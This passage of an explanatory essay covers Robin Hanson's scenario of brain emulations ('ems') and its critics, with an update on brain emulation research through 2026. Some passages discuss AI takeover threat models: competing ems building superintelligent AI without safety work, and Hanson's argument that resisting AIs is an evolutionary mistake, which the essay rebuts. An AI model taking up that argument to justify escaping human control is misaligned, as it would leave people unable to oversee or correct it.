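In the talk, Hanson told his audience to worry less about whether ems would let humans retire in peace than about what would follow the em era. Anna Salamon, who worked on the question with Shulman, came to a similar view. She says in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulation "is not a stable resting point", though it may help people build safe AI.

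Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, argued in a comment under Alexander's Slate Star Codex review that after two years of ems, somebody will build a superintelligent AI from scratch. Much will then depend on who builds it and how much effort they put into safety. Ems think faster than we do, so they could do safety work in less time. But they would be competing fiercely, and some would have altered their own minds and ended up with strange and unethical values.

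Speed may not help much if everyone has it. A kilo-em could do ten years of safety research in less than four days, but a rival could spend the same time building an AI without doing any. Kokotajlo thought humans might survive if at least one superintelligence had decent values and most of the others respected the spirit of the law, but he still called the scenario gloomy.

Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether it would be safer for emulation to come before AI written by hand. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, covers this comparison. He considered three possible advantages of emulation: engineers might understand better what the new minds could do, the minds would start with human motives, and the change might come more slowly. But he argued that people would have to get through both the arrival of ems and, some time later, the arrival of AI.

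Suppose, as a made-up example, that going straight to AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and the arrival of ems carries 10%. Developing ems first is then safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 11%. If the arrival of ems carried a 30% risk, the most that Hanson would allow for it, developing them first would be more dangerous even if the AI that followed were perfectly safe.

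Bostrom had another reason to be wary of pushing emulation research. Scientists who know a lot about brains, but not enough to emulate one, might build a brain-like AI first. The result could be a mind that they understood poorly and that didn't have the motives of any particular person.

Shulman argues for putting ems first because the loyalty that could make a superorganism dangerous could also make a treaty on AI enforceable. Two mistrustful governments could send out inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Any member could raise the alarm, messages home would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't attack using what they had learned. With enough such teams, rival superorganisms could in effect become a singleton and stop the race.

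A singleton of this kind could assign one copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman accepts that it might use these copies to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. He therefore thinks people might do best to influence the earliest ems, through careful selection and testing, because later copies would inherit their values.

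## What would happen to human values under this competition?

Shulman's advice to influence the earliest ems assumes that their copies would keep the same values. A new copy would start with its original's values, but the mix of values in the population could still change. Employers could copy some people far more than others, engineers could alter ems' minds, and ems could change as they age, as people do.

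Choosing which people to copy can only spread values that somebody already had, so ems would still want things that some human wants, though perhaps a very unusual human. Altering the copied minds could create values that no human has had. Hanson relies mostly on selection, while his critics worry most about alteration.

### Copying as natural selection

In 1994, Hanson argued that cheap copying would make the Darwinian selection of human values fast again. He cited *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a 1990 paper by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, for the underlying theory. If children inherit their parents' values, then values that lead people to raise more children become more common with each generation. After enough generations, a species should have values that produce the largest population its technology can support and the fastest growth it can sustain as technology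 improves.

People today don't have such values. Bostrom (2004) pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Like Hanson, he attributed this to evolutionary lag. Our tastes for sex, comfort and friendship helped our ancestors leave descendants, but the world has changed greatly in only about a dozen generations.

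Copying would remove the lag, and no second parent or school would dilute the values a new em inherits. The Hutterites, a North American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. If 1% of a population had families that size and passed on their values perfectly, while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, they would need about 80 years to become the majority. A group of ems that started at 1% and doubled every month would need seven months.

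Hanson expected the few workers whose willingness sets the wage to set the dominant values too. Most ems would therefore soon value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson used "low wages" to mean low pay for each piece of work, so selection would favour ability as well as low demands. For example, a lawyer who drafts two contracts a day for $30,000 a year costs less per contract than one who drafts one a day for $20,000.

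Selection would also favour ems who take risks with their copies. Suppose a copy costs $15,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $200,000. A clan that makes a thousand such copies spends $15 million and can expect to earn about $20 million, but around 900 of the copies will run out of money and end. Ems who think of each ending as a death will refuse this bet, leaving it to ems who agree with Hanson that an ending is little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Those ems will get richer and make more copies.

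In a footnote, he added that ems should be roughly risk-neutral over the long run but value the returns from any one short period roughly logarithmically. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. A clan with such values would gamble with one copy in a thousand but would never stake its whole fortune on one bet, however good the odds.

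Ems wouldn't become as poor or as numerous as possible. Clans that were too reluctant to copy themselves would be outgrown by others, while clans that copied themselves for company would grow quickly and then run short of money. Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earned the highest long-term return, so only frills that pay for themselves would last. He thought the desire for children would be the hardest to change. Early technology probably couldn't grow a baby's mind, and even when it could, copying an adult would be cheaper.

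The argument is strongest for the willingness to make copies, because an em who refuses leaves none. It is weaker for tastes that take little time or effort, such as a fondness for old songs, which competition will remove only if they make a clan noticeably less productive. With about a thousand big clans, employers also have a limited range of people to choose from.

*The Age of Em* uses a broader contrast between forager and farmer values, which Hanson summarises in *Our Big Oops*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. In his account, foragers under pressure became farmers, who worked more, went to war more, were more religious, and had more self-control and more children. Industry then made people rich, which eased the pressure, and they began drifting back towards forager habits such as travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity. Ems would be poor again, so by this reasoning they should move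 back towards farmer values, which fits Hanson's prediction that they would be hard-working, married and religious.

### Growing older

Once ems with the most extreme values had taken over, selection would have little variation left to act on until ems themselves changed. Hanson expected values to evolve after that only as fast as people's values can shift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances, though he thought there might be plenty of this kind of change. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, so an em with a million copies might try even harder to be different.

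However, a clan can undo the effects of age by going back to a saved copy. Hanson cites figures showing that painters who work by experiment do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a concept at 24 to 34. He expects most working ems to be near the most productive age for their trade. If so, a whole profession could share the outlook of, say, a 48-year-old woman for thousands of subjective years, with few younger or older people to disagree. Each time the clan restored the saved copy, it would lose whatever the older copy had learned, including any reasons she had found for changing her mind.

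### Alexander's ascended economy

Hanson expects some direct alteration of minds too. In 1994 he wrote that if drugs or even torture could change values usefully, somebody would probably use them, since experimenters could repeat every trial from an identical starting point. But he suspected people already varied enough for employers to find the workers they wanted. *The Age of Em* predicts modest tweaks. For example, ems might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch they could control, because sex takes time and attention and they wouldn't need it to reproduce.

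Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks employers would go much further. In his Slate Star Codex review, he says he can already suppress someone's sexuality with a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, and he expects em employers to do the equivalent "about ten minutes" into the new era. He is more worried about stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall help people focus, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body, and its employer can reload it from a backup if anything goes wrong. Engineers could also apply the simulated drug only to the parts of the brain where it helps. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy, and he thinks the employer could raise this em's dose instead of deleting it.

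He also noticed that the book never discusses wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. If ems controlled it, they could feel wonderful at any time, and nobody would need to ask whether they had enough leisure. If employers controlled it, Alexander thinks ems would be worse off than slaves, because they would never want to think about anything except their current task.

Employers would have a strong motive to pay for tweaks to ems. One reader of Overcoming Bias imagined an em altered to do the same work with 10% less computing. For an em earning $15,000 a year, that would save $1,500. If the researchers who made the change charged a licence fee of 5% of wages, or $750, the altered em would still be cheaper than its rivals and could take over its industry. With a billion such workers, the researchers would earn $750 billion a year.

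Alexander's larger fear is an economy that no longer serves anybody. He illustrates it with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, each time because it is profitable. Banks that only want to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. If every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines and factories forever with no purpose beyond its own growth.

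He calls this the ascended economy, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may have misread Land. He places ems on a spectrum between our world and the ascended economy. Ems with leisure time are closest to us, followed by ems without any, and then by fully tweaked ems, which are almost indistinguishable from machines. The best he can say for the last group is that generous use of wireheading would at least fill the world with pleasure.

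Many readers doubted that an economy could lose its consumers. Alexander tried to explain how it might happen in a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. But he conceded that such a closed loop should form only by accident, because the first companies exist to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and humans own the shares at the end of every chain. Similar accidents do happen, as when two pricing programs, responding to each other, pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

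Alexander also suggested that purposes might get lost gradually. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its eventual customers, and each layer serves the next imperfectly, the mine could end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer kept 99% of the previous layer's purpose, only 37% would be left after a hundred. He gave no evidence that purposes are lost this way, and customers who got the wrong goods would usually complain or stop buying. The weakest point in his chain is therefore ownership, because software that owned its own shares wouldn't need to satisfy customers on anyone else's behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) later developed a related worry about AI.

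Alexander didn't think the future would look like this, because he expected a superintelligent AI to appear in some laboratory first. He presented the ascended economy as what would follow if Hanson's other assumptions held but the workers weren't human-like. He accepted that biological humans might survive for a while in enclaves like those of the Amish, but complained that nearly everything else would be pointless.

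### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that Alexander had too little respect for how human minds work. Evolution gave us our habits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start again. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. Letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who build friendships and handle office politics often do better than those who focus only on the task. Love and sex help people form such bonds.

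Hanson's reply is convincing for ems who do complicated jobs over many subjective years. Stimulants can help someone concentrate for an afternoon, but Alexander gives no evidence that a manager who took them constantly would make better decisions over a decade. The reply does much less to protect spurs, who would do most of the work without ever needing a break. A spur that lasts an hour has no time for office politics, and one checking a page of figures has no use for a wandering mind. Employers could tweak spurs heavily and leave the original em, who does need judgement and friends, largely unchanged.

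The two also disagreed about what such lives are worth. Hanson accused Alexander of finding value only in sex, leisure and stray thoughts, which he thought ironic because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays. We admire workaholics today, Hanson argued, so we should be able to value ems who care mostly about their work. Similarly, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against judging an em's life by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families. He thought that how much people now enjoy their work is a slightly better guide. Selection should raise that average, since people who love their jobs would agree to have more copies made of themselves.

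Hanson is right that devotion to work doesn't make a life worthless. Alexander went too far when he wondered what it would mean for ems devoted to work to be conscious, since a surgeon absorbed in an operation is as conscious as anyone on holiday. But his main concern was workers who can't think about anything else because an employer controls their reward centres. The surgeon can doubt her career and leave it. Hanson's examples of admirable workaholics all have that freedom, so they don't show that a worker without it would be living well.

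### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Twelve years before the book came out, Bostrom described how competition among uploads could remove what makes life valuable. In one scenario, engineers learn to separate the abilities in a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then buy time on a better arithmetic module instead of keeping its own, and eventually hires others to handle its language and even its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and lose out to their rivals. The result might be a society with structures more intelligent than anything today but no conscious beings.

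Hanson's em era ends once people can take minds apart, so Bostrom's outsourcers would come later.

Bostrom's other scenario could happen while ems were still whole minds. Workers remain conscious, but the most successful ones do nothing except intense, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. Humour, art, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anybody compete.

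Competition might still preserve some activities that look useless, because they can show off useful qualities. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, and people may dance or write poetry partly for similar reasons. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities instead of displaying them, just as a lender checks a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch. Bostrom added that a surviving display might be worthless in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in north-west America, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth.

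He distinguished dying out from shrinking as a share of the world, and the difference matters a great deal in Hanson's short era. Suppose two em cities start at the same size. One doubles every 30 days, while the other spends enough on art and leisure that it takes 33. After two years, the second city would be only about a fifth the size of the first, but it would still have grown more than four million-fold. Its residents could go on living as they liked, provided the first city respected their property. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster if most of the world's resources went to minds with no worthwhile experiences, because those resources could have supported better lives.

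The leisurely city can't solve this alone, because any money it spends on good lives slows it down further. Bostrom considered taxing the most mindless kinds of work and subsidising agents with worthwhile lives, but he concluded that only a singleton could do so without falling behind competitors. He also doubted that individuals would voluntarily pay enough, because even if a million people all wanted good lives to exist in the distant future, each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference.

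Bostrom's paper warns against assuming that evolution leads somewhere good, though he says there is no strong reason to think the bad scenarios either likely or unlikely. His remedy, a singleton, could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Sandberg connects the paper to Alexander's argument in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and says researchers don't yet have good tools for analysing such scenarios.

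### Descendants who would horrify us

Hanson thinks every new era looks dreadful to people from the one before. He writes in *The Age of Em* that ems' lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers'. He says readers who want to prevent the em world may be correct that doing so "holds them true to their core values", but that they should first look at that world as a typical resident would and consider what ems would criticise about us.

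He later applied the same idea to AI in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that future humans were never going to share our values anyway. Human cultures can vary enormously, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to become more than 50 times faster within about a century. People alive now might then share the world with powerful descendants whose values they find alien. The em era would be even more extreme, because after two calendar years kilo-ems would be separated from us by about as much history as we are from the Roman Empire.

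Hanson also fears that people will reject the future once they see it clearly. He says the public turned against nuclear energy after picturing it vividly, and that progress will stop if voters reject each big change in turn. His essay in the magazine Quillette, *What are reasonable AI fears?*, attributes part of the fear of AI to "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance of what future AIs might be like". In another essay there, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argued that AIs are our descendants because we pass on to them things like laughter, law, friendship and music. Natural selection favours instincts that support one's descendants, even strange ones, so he called fighting AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake".

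That last argument is weak, because people have no duty to want what natural selection favours. Hanson himself started in 1994 from the premise that they often don't. Bostrom had already answered a similar argument by imagining a plague that kills all mammals. The plague would be fitter than the mammals, but their extinction wouldn't be good.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that Hanson's comparison between AIs and future humans depends on AIs being more like us than people who fear them expect, and on future humans being less like us. If both are true, fearing AIs much more than future humans is a kind of favouritism. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that everybody dies in the feared AI scenario, a difference Hanson had hardly discussed. Hanson does think a single runaway AI would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property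 of obsolete humans, so his argument applies more to changed values than to violence.

Alexander objects to approving of future values before knowing what they are. Some people, he says, reason that their ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism and were wrong, so whatever their own descendants believe must be an improvement. He once read a science fiction story set in an otherwise typical imagined future in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander argues that people can cheerfully approve of all future values only because they picture values slightly more progressive than their own.

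He is right that blanket approval is incoherent. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong can't also approve in advance of a society that celebrates it, unless she gives up her view of cruelty. She can reasonably admit that some of her views are probably mistaken and that later people may know better. But her descendants' disagreement would give her some reason to doubt herself if new evidence or arguments had changed their minds, and almost none if they thought differently because employers had copied the people who cost least to run.

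Hanson grants that readers may be right to reject the em world, so he doesn't quite make the mistake Alexander describes. Alexander gives him credit for describing values that upset people, but isn't sure whether he deserves credit for not being upset himself. Alexander admits that a world of ems who are happy to work eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but he would still defend his own "provincial arbitrary values" against it. His position is consistent, but it gives an em no reason to agree with him.

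### Cultural drift

Hanson has since become worried about changing values too, though for nearly the opposite reason to Bostrom. He thinks human cultures now face too little competition. Three centuries ago, he writes in *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly wiped out those with harmful customs. Peace and wealth have since removed most of that pressure, and global elites have merged into something like a single culture. Meanwhile the world changes much faster, and people admire activists who change morals. Customs can therefore move in harmful directions for a long time before anything corrects them, which Hanson calls cultural drift.

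Hanson's concern is with shared norms. He excludes habits that a firm or a person can change alone, because businesses still compete and copy each other's successes. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an account of a talk he gave in 2024, traces this concern to his view that evolution between species, and likewise between cultures, matters more than evolution within them. With few separate cultures left, selection between them has few alternatives to act on.

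His clearest example is falling birth rates. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, another Overcoming Bias post, he says that world births peaked in 2016 and that the population will start to shrink in about 30 years, after which innovation will come to a halt. Small religious groups such as the Amish double every 20 years. At that rate, a group of one million would reach 33 billion in three centuries, so he thinks such groups could replace today's dominant culture. This forecast relies on the strong assumption that their children will keep the same customs for about fifteen generations while the world around them changes.

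Ems could bring competition back. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that capitalism could shape the culture of AIs or ems strongly enough to end cultural drift, as long as people don't protect them from markets or force them to follow human culture. His proposed solution thus relies on the competition that Bostrom and Alexander fear. Hanson's post doesn't address one commenter's question of why humans should want AI cultures to adapt better, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

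His advice on values has also become more cautious. In the post on slogans, he writes "Change hows but not whys", meaning that people should experiment freely with methods but be conservative about basic goals. This is in tension with his earlier advice not to fear descendants whose goals have changed. He can reconcile the two only by judging change by whether it helps a culture survive, a standard his critics reject. This shift in his views has been painful for him. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that he loves his culture deeply, now sees it as broken, and feels betrayed.

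In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson, like Bostrom, proposes steering cultural change deliberately. Bostrom wanted to change the conditions of competition so that they reward what we already value, whereas Hanson wants people to learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent forms of government, and then change their values to care more about their culture's survival. He suggests that people might find it easier to care about goals that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space.

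Hanson argues that a culture that dies out can't protect anything its members cared about. That is true, but it means survival matters partly because it protects those things, and a culture that gave them up one by one to survive would have little left to protect. He comes close to accepting this when he advises people who want to preserve democracy, gender equality or open inquiry to build them into cultures that can compete.

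## Why did Hanson expect emulation before AI, and what has happened since?

The em economy depends on ems arriving before software that can do their jobs more cheaply. When Hanson wrote the book, AI researchers generally predicted in surveys that human-level AI was less than 50 years away, while Hanson expected ems to take about a century. He still expected ems first because he thought human-level AI would take centuries longer than the researchers predicted.

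### Centuries to write a mind

When Hanson met experienced AI researchers, he asked them how far their own field had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. According to Alexander's Slate Star Codex review, they answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander gives Hanson's conclusion as at least 400 years, which follows from the 5% answer.

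Hanson's question has an advantage over a survey that asks for the date of human-level AI, because someone who has worked on machine translation for 20 years has seen the field's progress, whereas the date is a guess. But nobody knows how far away human ability is, so an estimate of the percentage of progress toward it is also partly a guess. The calculation also assumes that research continues at the same pace. Hanson defended this assumption by arguing that more funding usually produces a much less than proportionate increase in progress.

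But even a weak effect of funding would shorten the time needed considerably. If spending on AI grew tenfold and progress only tripled, a field that had covered 5% of the distance would need about 127 more years instead of 380, and one that had covered 10% would need 60 instead of 180. Hanson's estimate of a century for ems falls between 60 and 127 years, so either technology could come first.

The arithmetic supports a belief Hanson had held since 1994, that people can copy the brain's software long before they can write anything as good. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he explained why writing it should be so hard. Programmers divide their work into modules, separate parts that exchange information in a few agreed ways, because this makes programs smaller and quicker to build. Hanson expects the brain's software to be "a marvel of integration and abstraction"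 by comparison. He also thinks modular programs rot faster, meaning they become harder to change as they age. He concluded that for a long time artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what they do best.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander thought Hanson had held AI forecasts and em forecasts to different standards. For AI, Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of informal conversations. For ems, as far as Alexander could tell, he asked no neuroscientists for a date and relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists who weren't neuroscientists or scanning specialists. The complaint is fair, and it shows that Hanson had little evidence for his estimate that ems would arrive within about a century, though not that ems are far away.

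Alexander also looked up the study Hanson cited on research funding, a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues. It relates government spending on agricultural research to crop yields, and covers neither other fields nor private funding. Alexander added that private research spending usually has a much larger effect than public spending. That difference turned out to be important, because private firms have since paid for most of the growth in AI.

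His third objection came from the history of engineering. People built cars by working out how to burn fuel in an engine, not by copying muscles. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. Power stations burn coal or split uranium and don't use the chemistry that gives cells energy. In each case, engineers found their own solution before anyone understood the biological one.

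Hanson could answer that emulation requires understanding only the brain's cells, not the brain as a whole. But Alexander wrote that even copying biology slavishly is "really hard". Whoever builds the emulator has to know which details of a cell matter, and Alexander listed several that neuroscientists hadn't settled, such as the role of small molecules and of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

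By 2016, a $1.3 billion European project to simulate part of a rat's brain had become a notorious failure. OpenWorm, a project to simulate a tiny roundworm with 302 neurons, was "reluctant to make bold claims about its current resemblance to biological behavior". Meanwhile, AI programs were beating chess grandmasters.

Alexander suspected that Hanson's scenario appealed to people for the same reason that *Star Wars* has human pilots. Spaceships that can cross the galaxy shouldn't need pilots, but audiences want to watch people. Ems fall in love and go on holiday, which makes them much easier to write about than an inhuman AI. This may explain why readers like the book, but it isn't evidence about which technology will come first.

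### Doubts about the order

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, liked the book but doubted its assumption that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. Hanson's scenario needs this to hold even after ems arrive, because ems must live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds AI from scratch. A kilo-em lives through three centuries in under four months, so Hanson is assuming that a huge population of fast, talented researchers would fail to build AI for all that time.

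McCluskey also questioned Hanson's limit on tweaks to em minds. Hanson accepted that engineers might improve these minds quickly, but by no more than a doubling of IQ before returns diminished. McCluskey pointed out that somebody might emulate a bonobo, tweak its intelligence and end up with something smarter than a human. That would require only a small change to Hanson's assumptions, but the resulting world would be harder to analyse.

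Bostrom's safety concern that brain research might produce a brain-like AI before it produces ems is also a reason to doubt that ems would come first. To build one, engineers might need only one or two general principles, such as how the cortex changes its connections as it learns, and could fill in the rest with ordinary engineering. Scientists would probably discover those principles while still working on the scans and cell models that emulation requires.

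Hanson can escape this argument only if partial knowledge of the brain is useless. Neuroscience has probably mattered less to AI than either side assumed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an extra $100 million spent on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The estimate is very rough, and the memo's author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations. But it fits the recent history of AI, which has depended far more on computing power and data than on brain scans.

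### From a worm to a mouse

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. It covers how to scan a brain, how to turn the scan into a working model, and what computers would be needed to run it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50%, though the date depended heavily on which features of neurons turn out to be essential.

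Their hardware estimates have proved optimistic. They thought a model of the brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that a $1 million computer might reach this speed as early as 2019. At the price of $30,000 per chip used earlier, $1 million buys 33 H100s, which together do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of the kind that brain models need, several hundred times too few.

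Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed what has happened since the roadmap in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Under their strict definition, an emulation must give the same outputs as a brain for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to give the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

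The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with a few from later work.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | About half | Basic movement, without learning |
| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain scanned, correction under way | About 80% of the brain | Some responses to moving scenes |
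| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete since 2024 | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Full size, with guessed wiring |

A wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain, even a worm's. It shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs, and the easiest way to find that out is to watch the neurons working. This is hard in a crawling worm, whose head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. Researchers have recorded about half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that can move. Alexander's worm therefore still hasn't been emulated after 40 years, although the best current model, BAAIWorm, can reproduce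 its basic movements.

The biggest advance has been in work on flies. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they fed sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. They had to silence most of the rest of the brain, and the model can't learn, but the result shows that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour.

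In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections that software detected. Human experts have checked only a small fraction of the neurons, and checking is slow because mouse neurons are large and have many branches. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 35,000 working lives.

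AI is now removing much of this work. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER, released in 2025, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, which would reduce the total for a mouse to about 440 working lives. Scientists can also swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size with a polymer like the one in nappies, so the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. A research organisation called E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins to make neurons easier to tell apart. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse wiring diagram would take up to 17 years, with checking alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in five years for about $100 million.

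Recording live brains is improving much more slowly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, reports that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Today's best methods can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording a whole mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second, and a human brain 17 trillion. At fivefold growth per decade, recording would reach mouse scale in about 40 years and human scale in about 85.

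The human figure is close to Hanson's estimate of a century, but the match is a coincidence, and physical limits may stop the trend much sooner. Light scatters in deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply them to scans of larger brains. Nobody knows yet whether this will work, and human emulation depends on it more than on any scanning technology.

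### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. For example, one pair controls steering and another neuron sets walking speed. Separate software, already trained to imitate real flies, turns these commands into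 leg movements. The movement changes what the virtual fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Shiu worked on the project, and the team acknowledged its limits. They chose some links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity on screen had little effect on what the fly did, and the model left out learning, hunger and hormones.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The body software could already produce walking, grooming and feeding movements. A script that triggered grooming when the fly was dusty, feeding when it touched sugar and forward walking otherwise would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even random signals can produce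 what looks like fly behaviour when the body software generates so much of the movement.

Andregg told The Verge that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replied that, by this standard, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

The critics are right about the word "upload", and their objection suggests a simple test. Eon could keep the same body and rewire the brain model at random. If the simulated fly still walked to the banana and cleaned itself, the wiring would have contributed very little. The Carboncopies Foundation wants a harder test, which a model could pass only by working as a fly's brain does. That test would compare activity in the model with activity in living flies, including when the fly isn't doing a task.

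### When a human em might arrive

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than this.

Even with the longest delay, a human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s, before Hanson's century is over. Emulation is therefore not behind the schedule he gave in 2016, though Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

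However, the human model Schons expects in the 2040s isn't an em in Hanson's sense. He thinks the first one will combine data from many brains, so it won't be any particular person. The employers in Hanson's scenario want copies of the best lawyer alive, which requires a scan of her brain good enough to preserve what she knows. The model Schons describes would have no legal training and no memory of having been a lawyer.

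Most current brain models also leave out the slow changes in neural connections through which people learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That isn't long enough even for a spur, which has to remember at the end of an hour what it was doing at the start. Slight errors in the learning rules might not make an em incoherent, but according to the paper they would probably make it act like someone who has been taking a drug for years, with altered moods, learning and personality. Researchers can't easily check the rules, because the methods that show individual connections in detail destroy the tissue.

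The first ems would also be extremely expensive, mainly because a computer would have to hold the state of more than 100 trillion connections in memory and read it quickly. The LessWrong memo estimates that one em running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. Schons gives 20,000 for a much simpler model, on better hardware. At the $20,000 a year per chip worked out earlier, 20,000 chips would cost $400 million a year, compared with the $15,000 used in the examples above.

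If costs halve every two and a half years, they would take about 30 years to fall from $400 million to $100,000, roughly what a skilled worker earns. The estimate is uncertain because memory may not get cheaper as quickly as processing. But it suggests that Hanson's second assumption, cheap hardware, could hold around the time he expected, if scientists have solved everything else by then.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China came closer than anyone has to running a brain of human size, simulating 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only 600 connections, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

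### Software that nobody wrote

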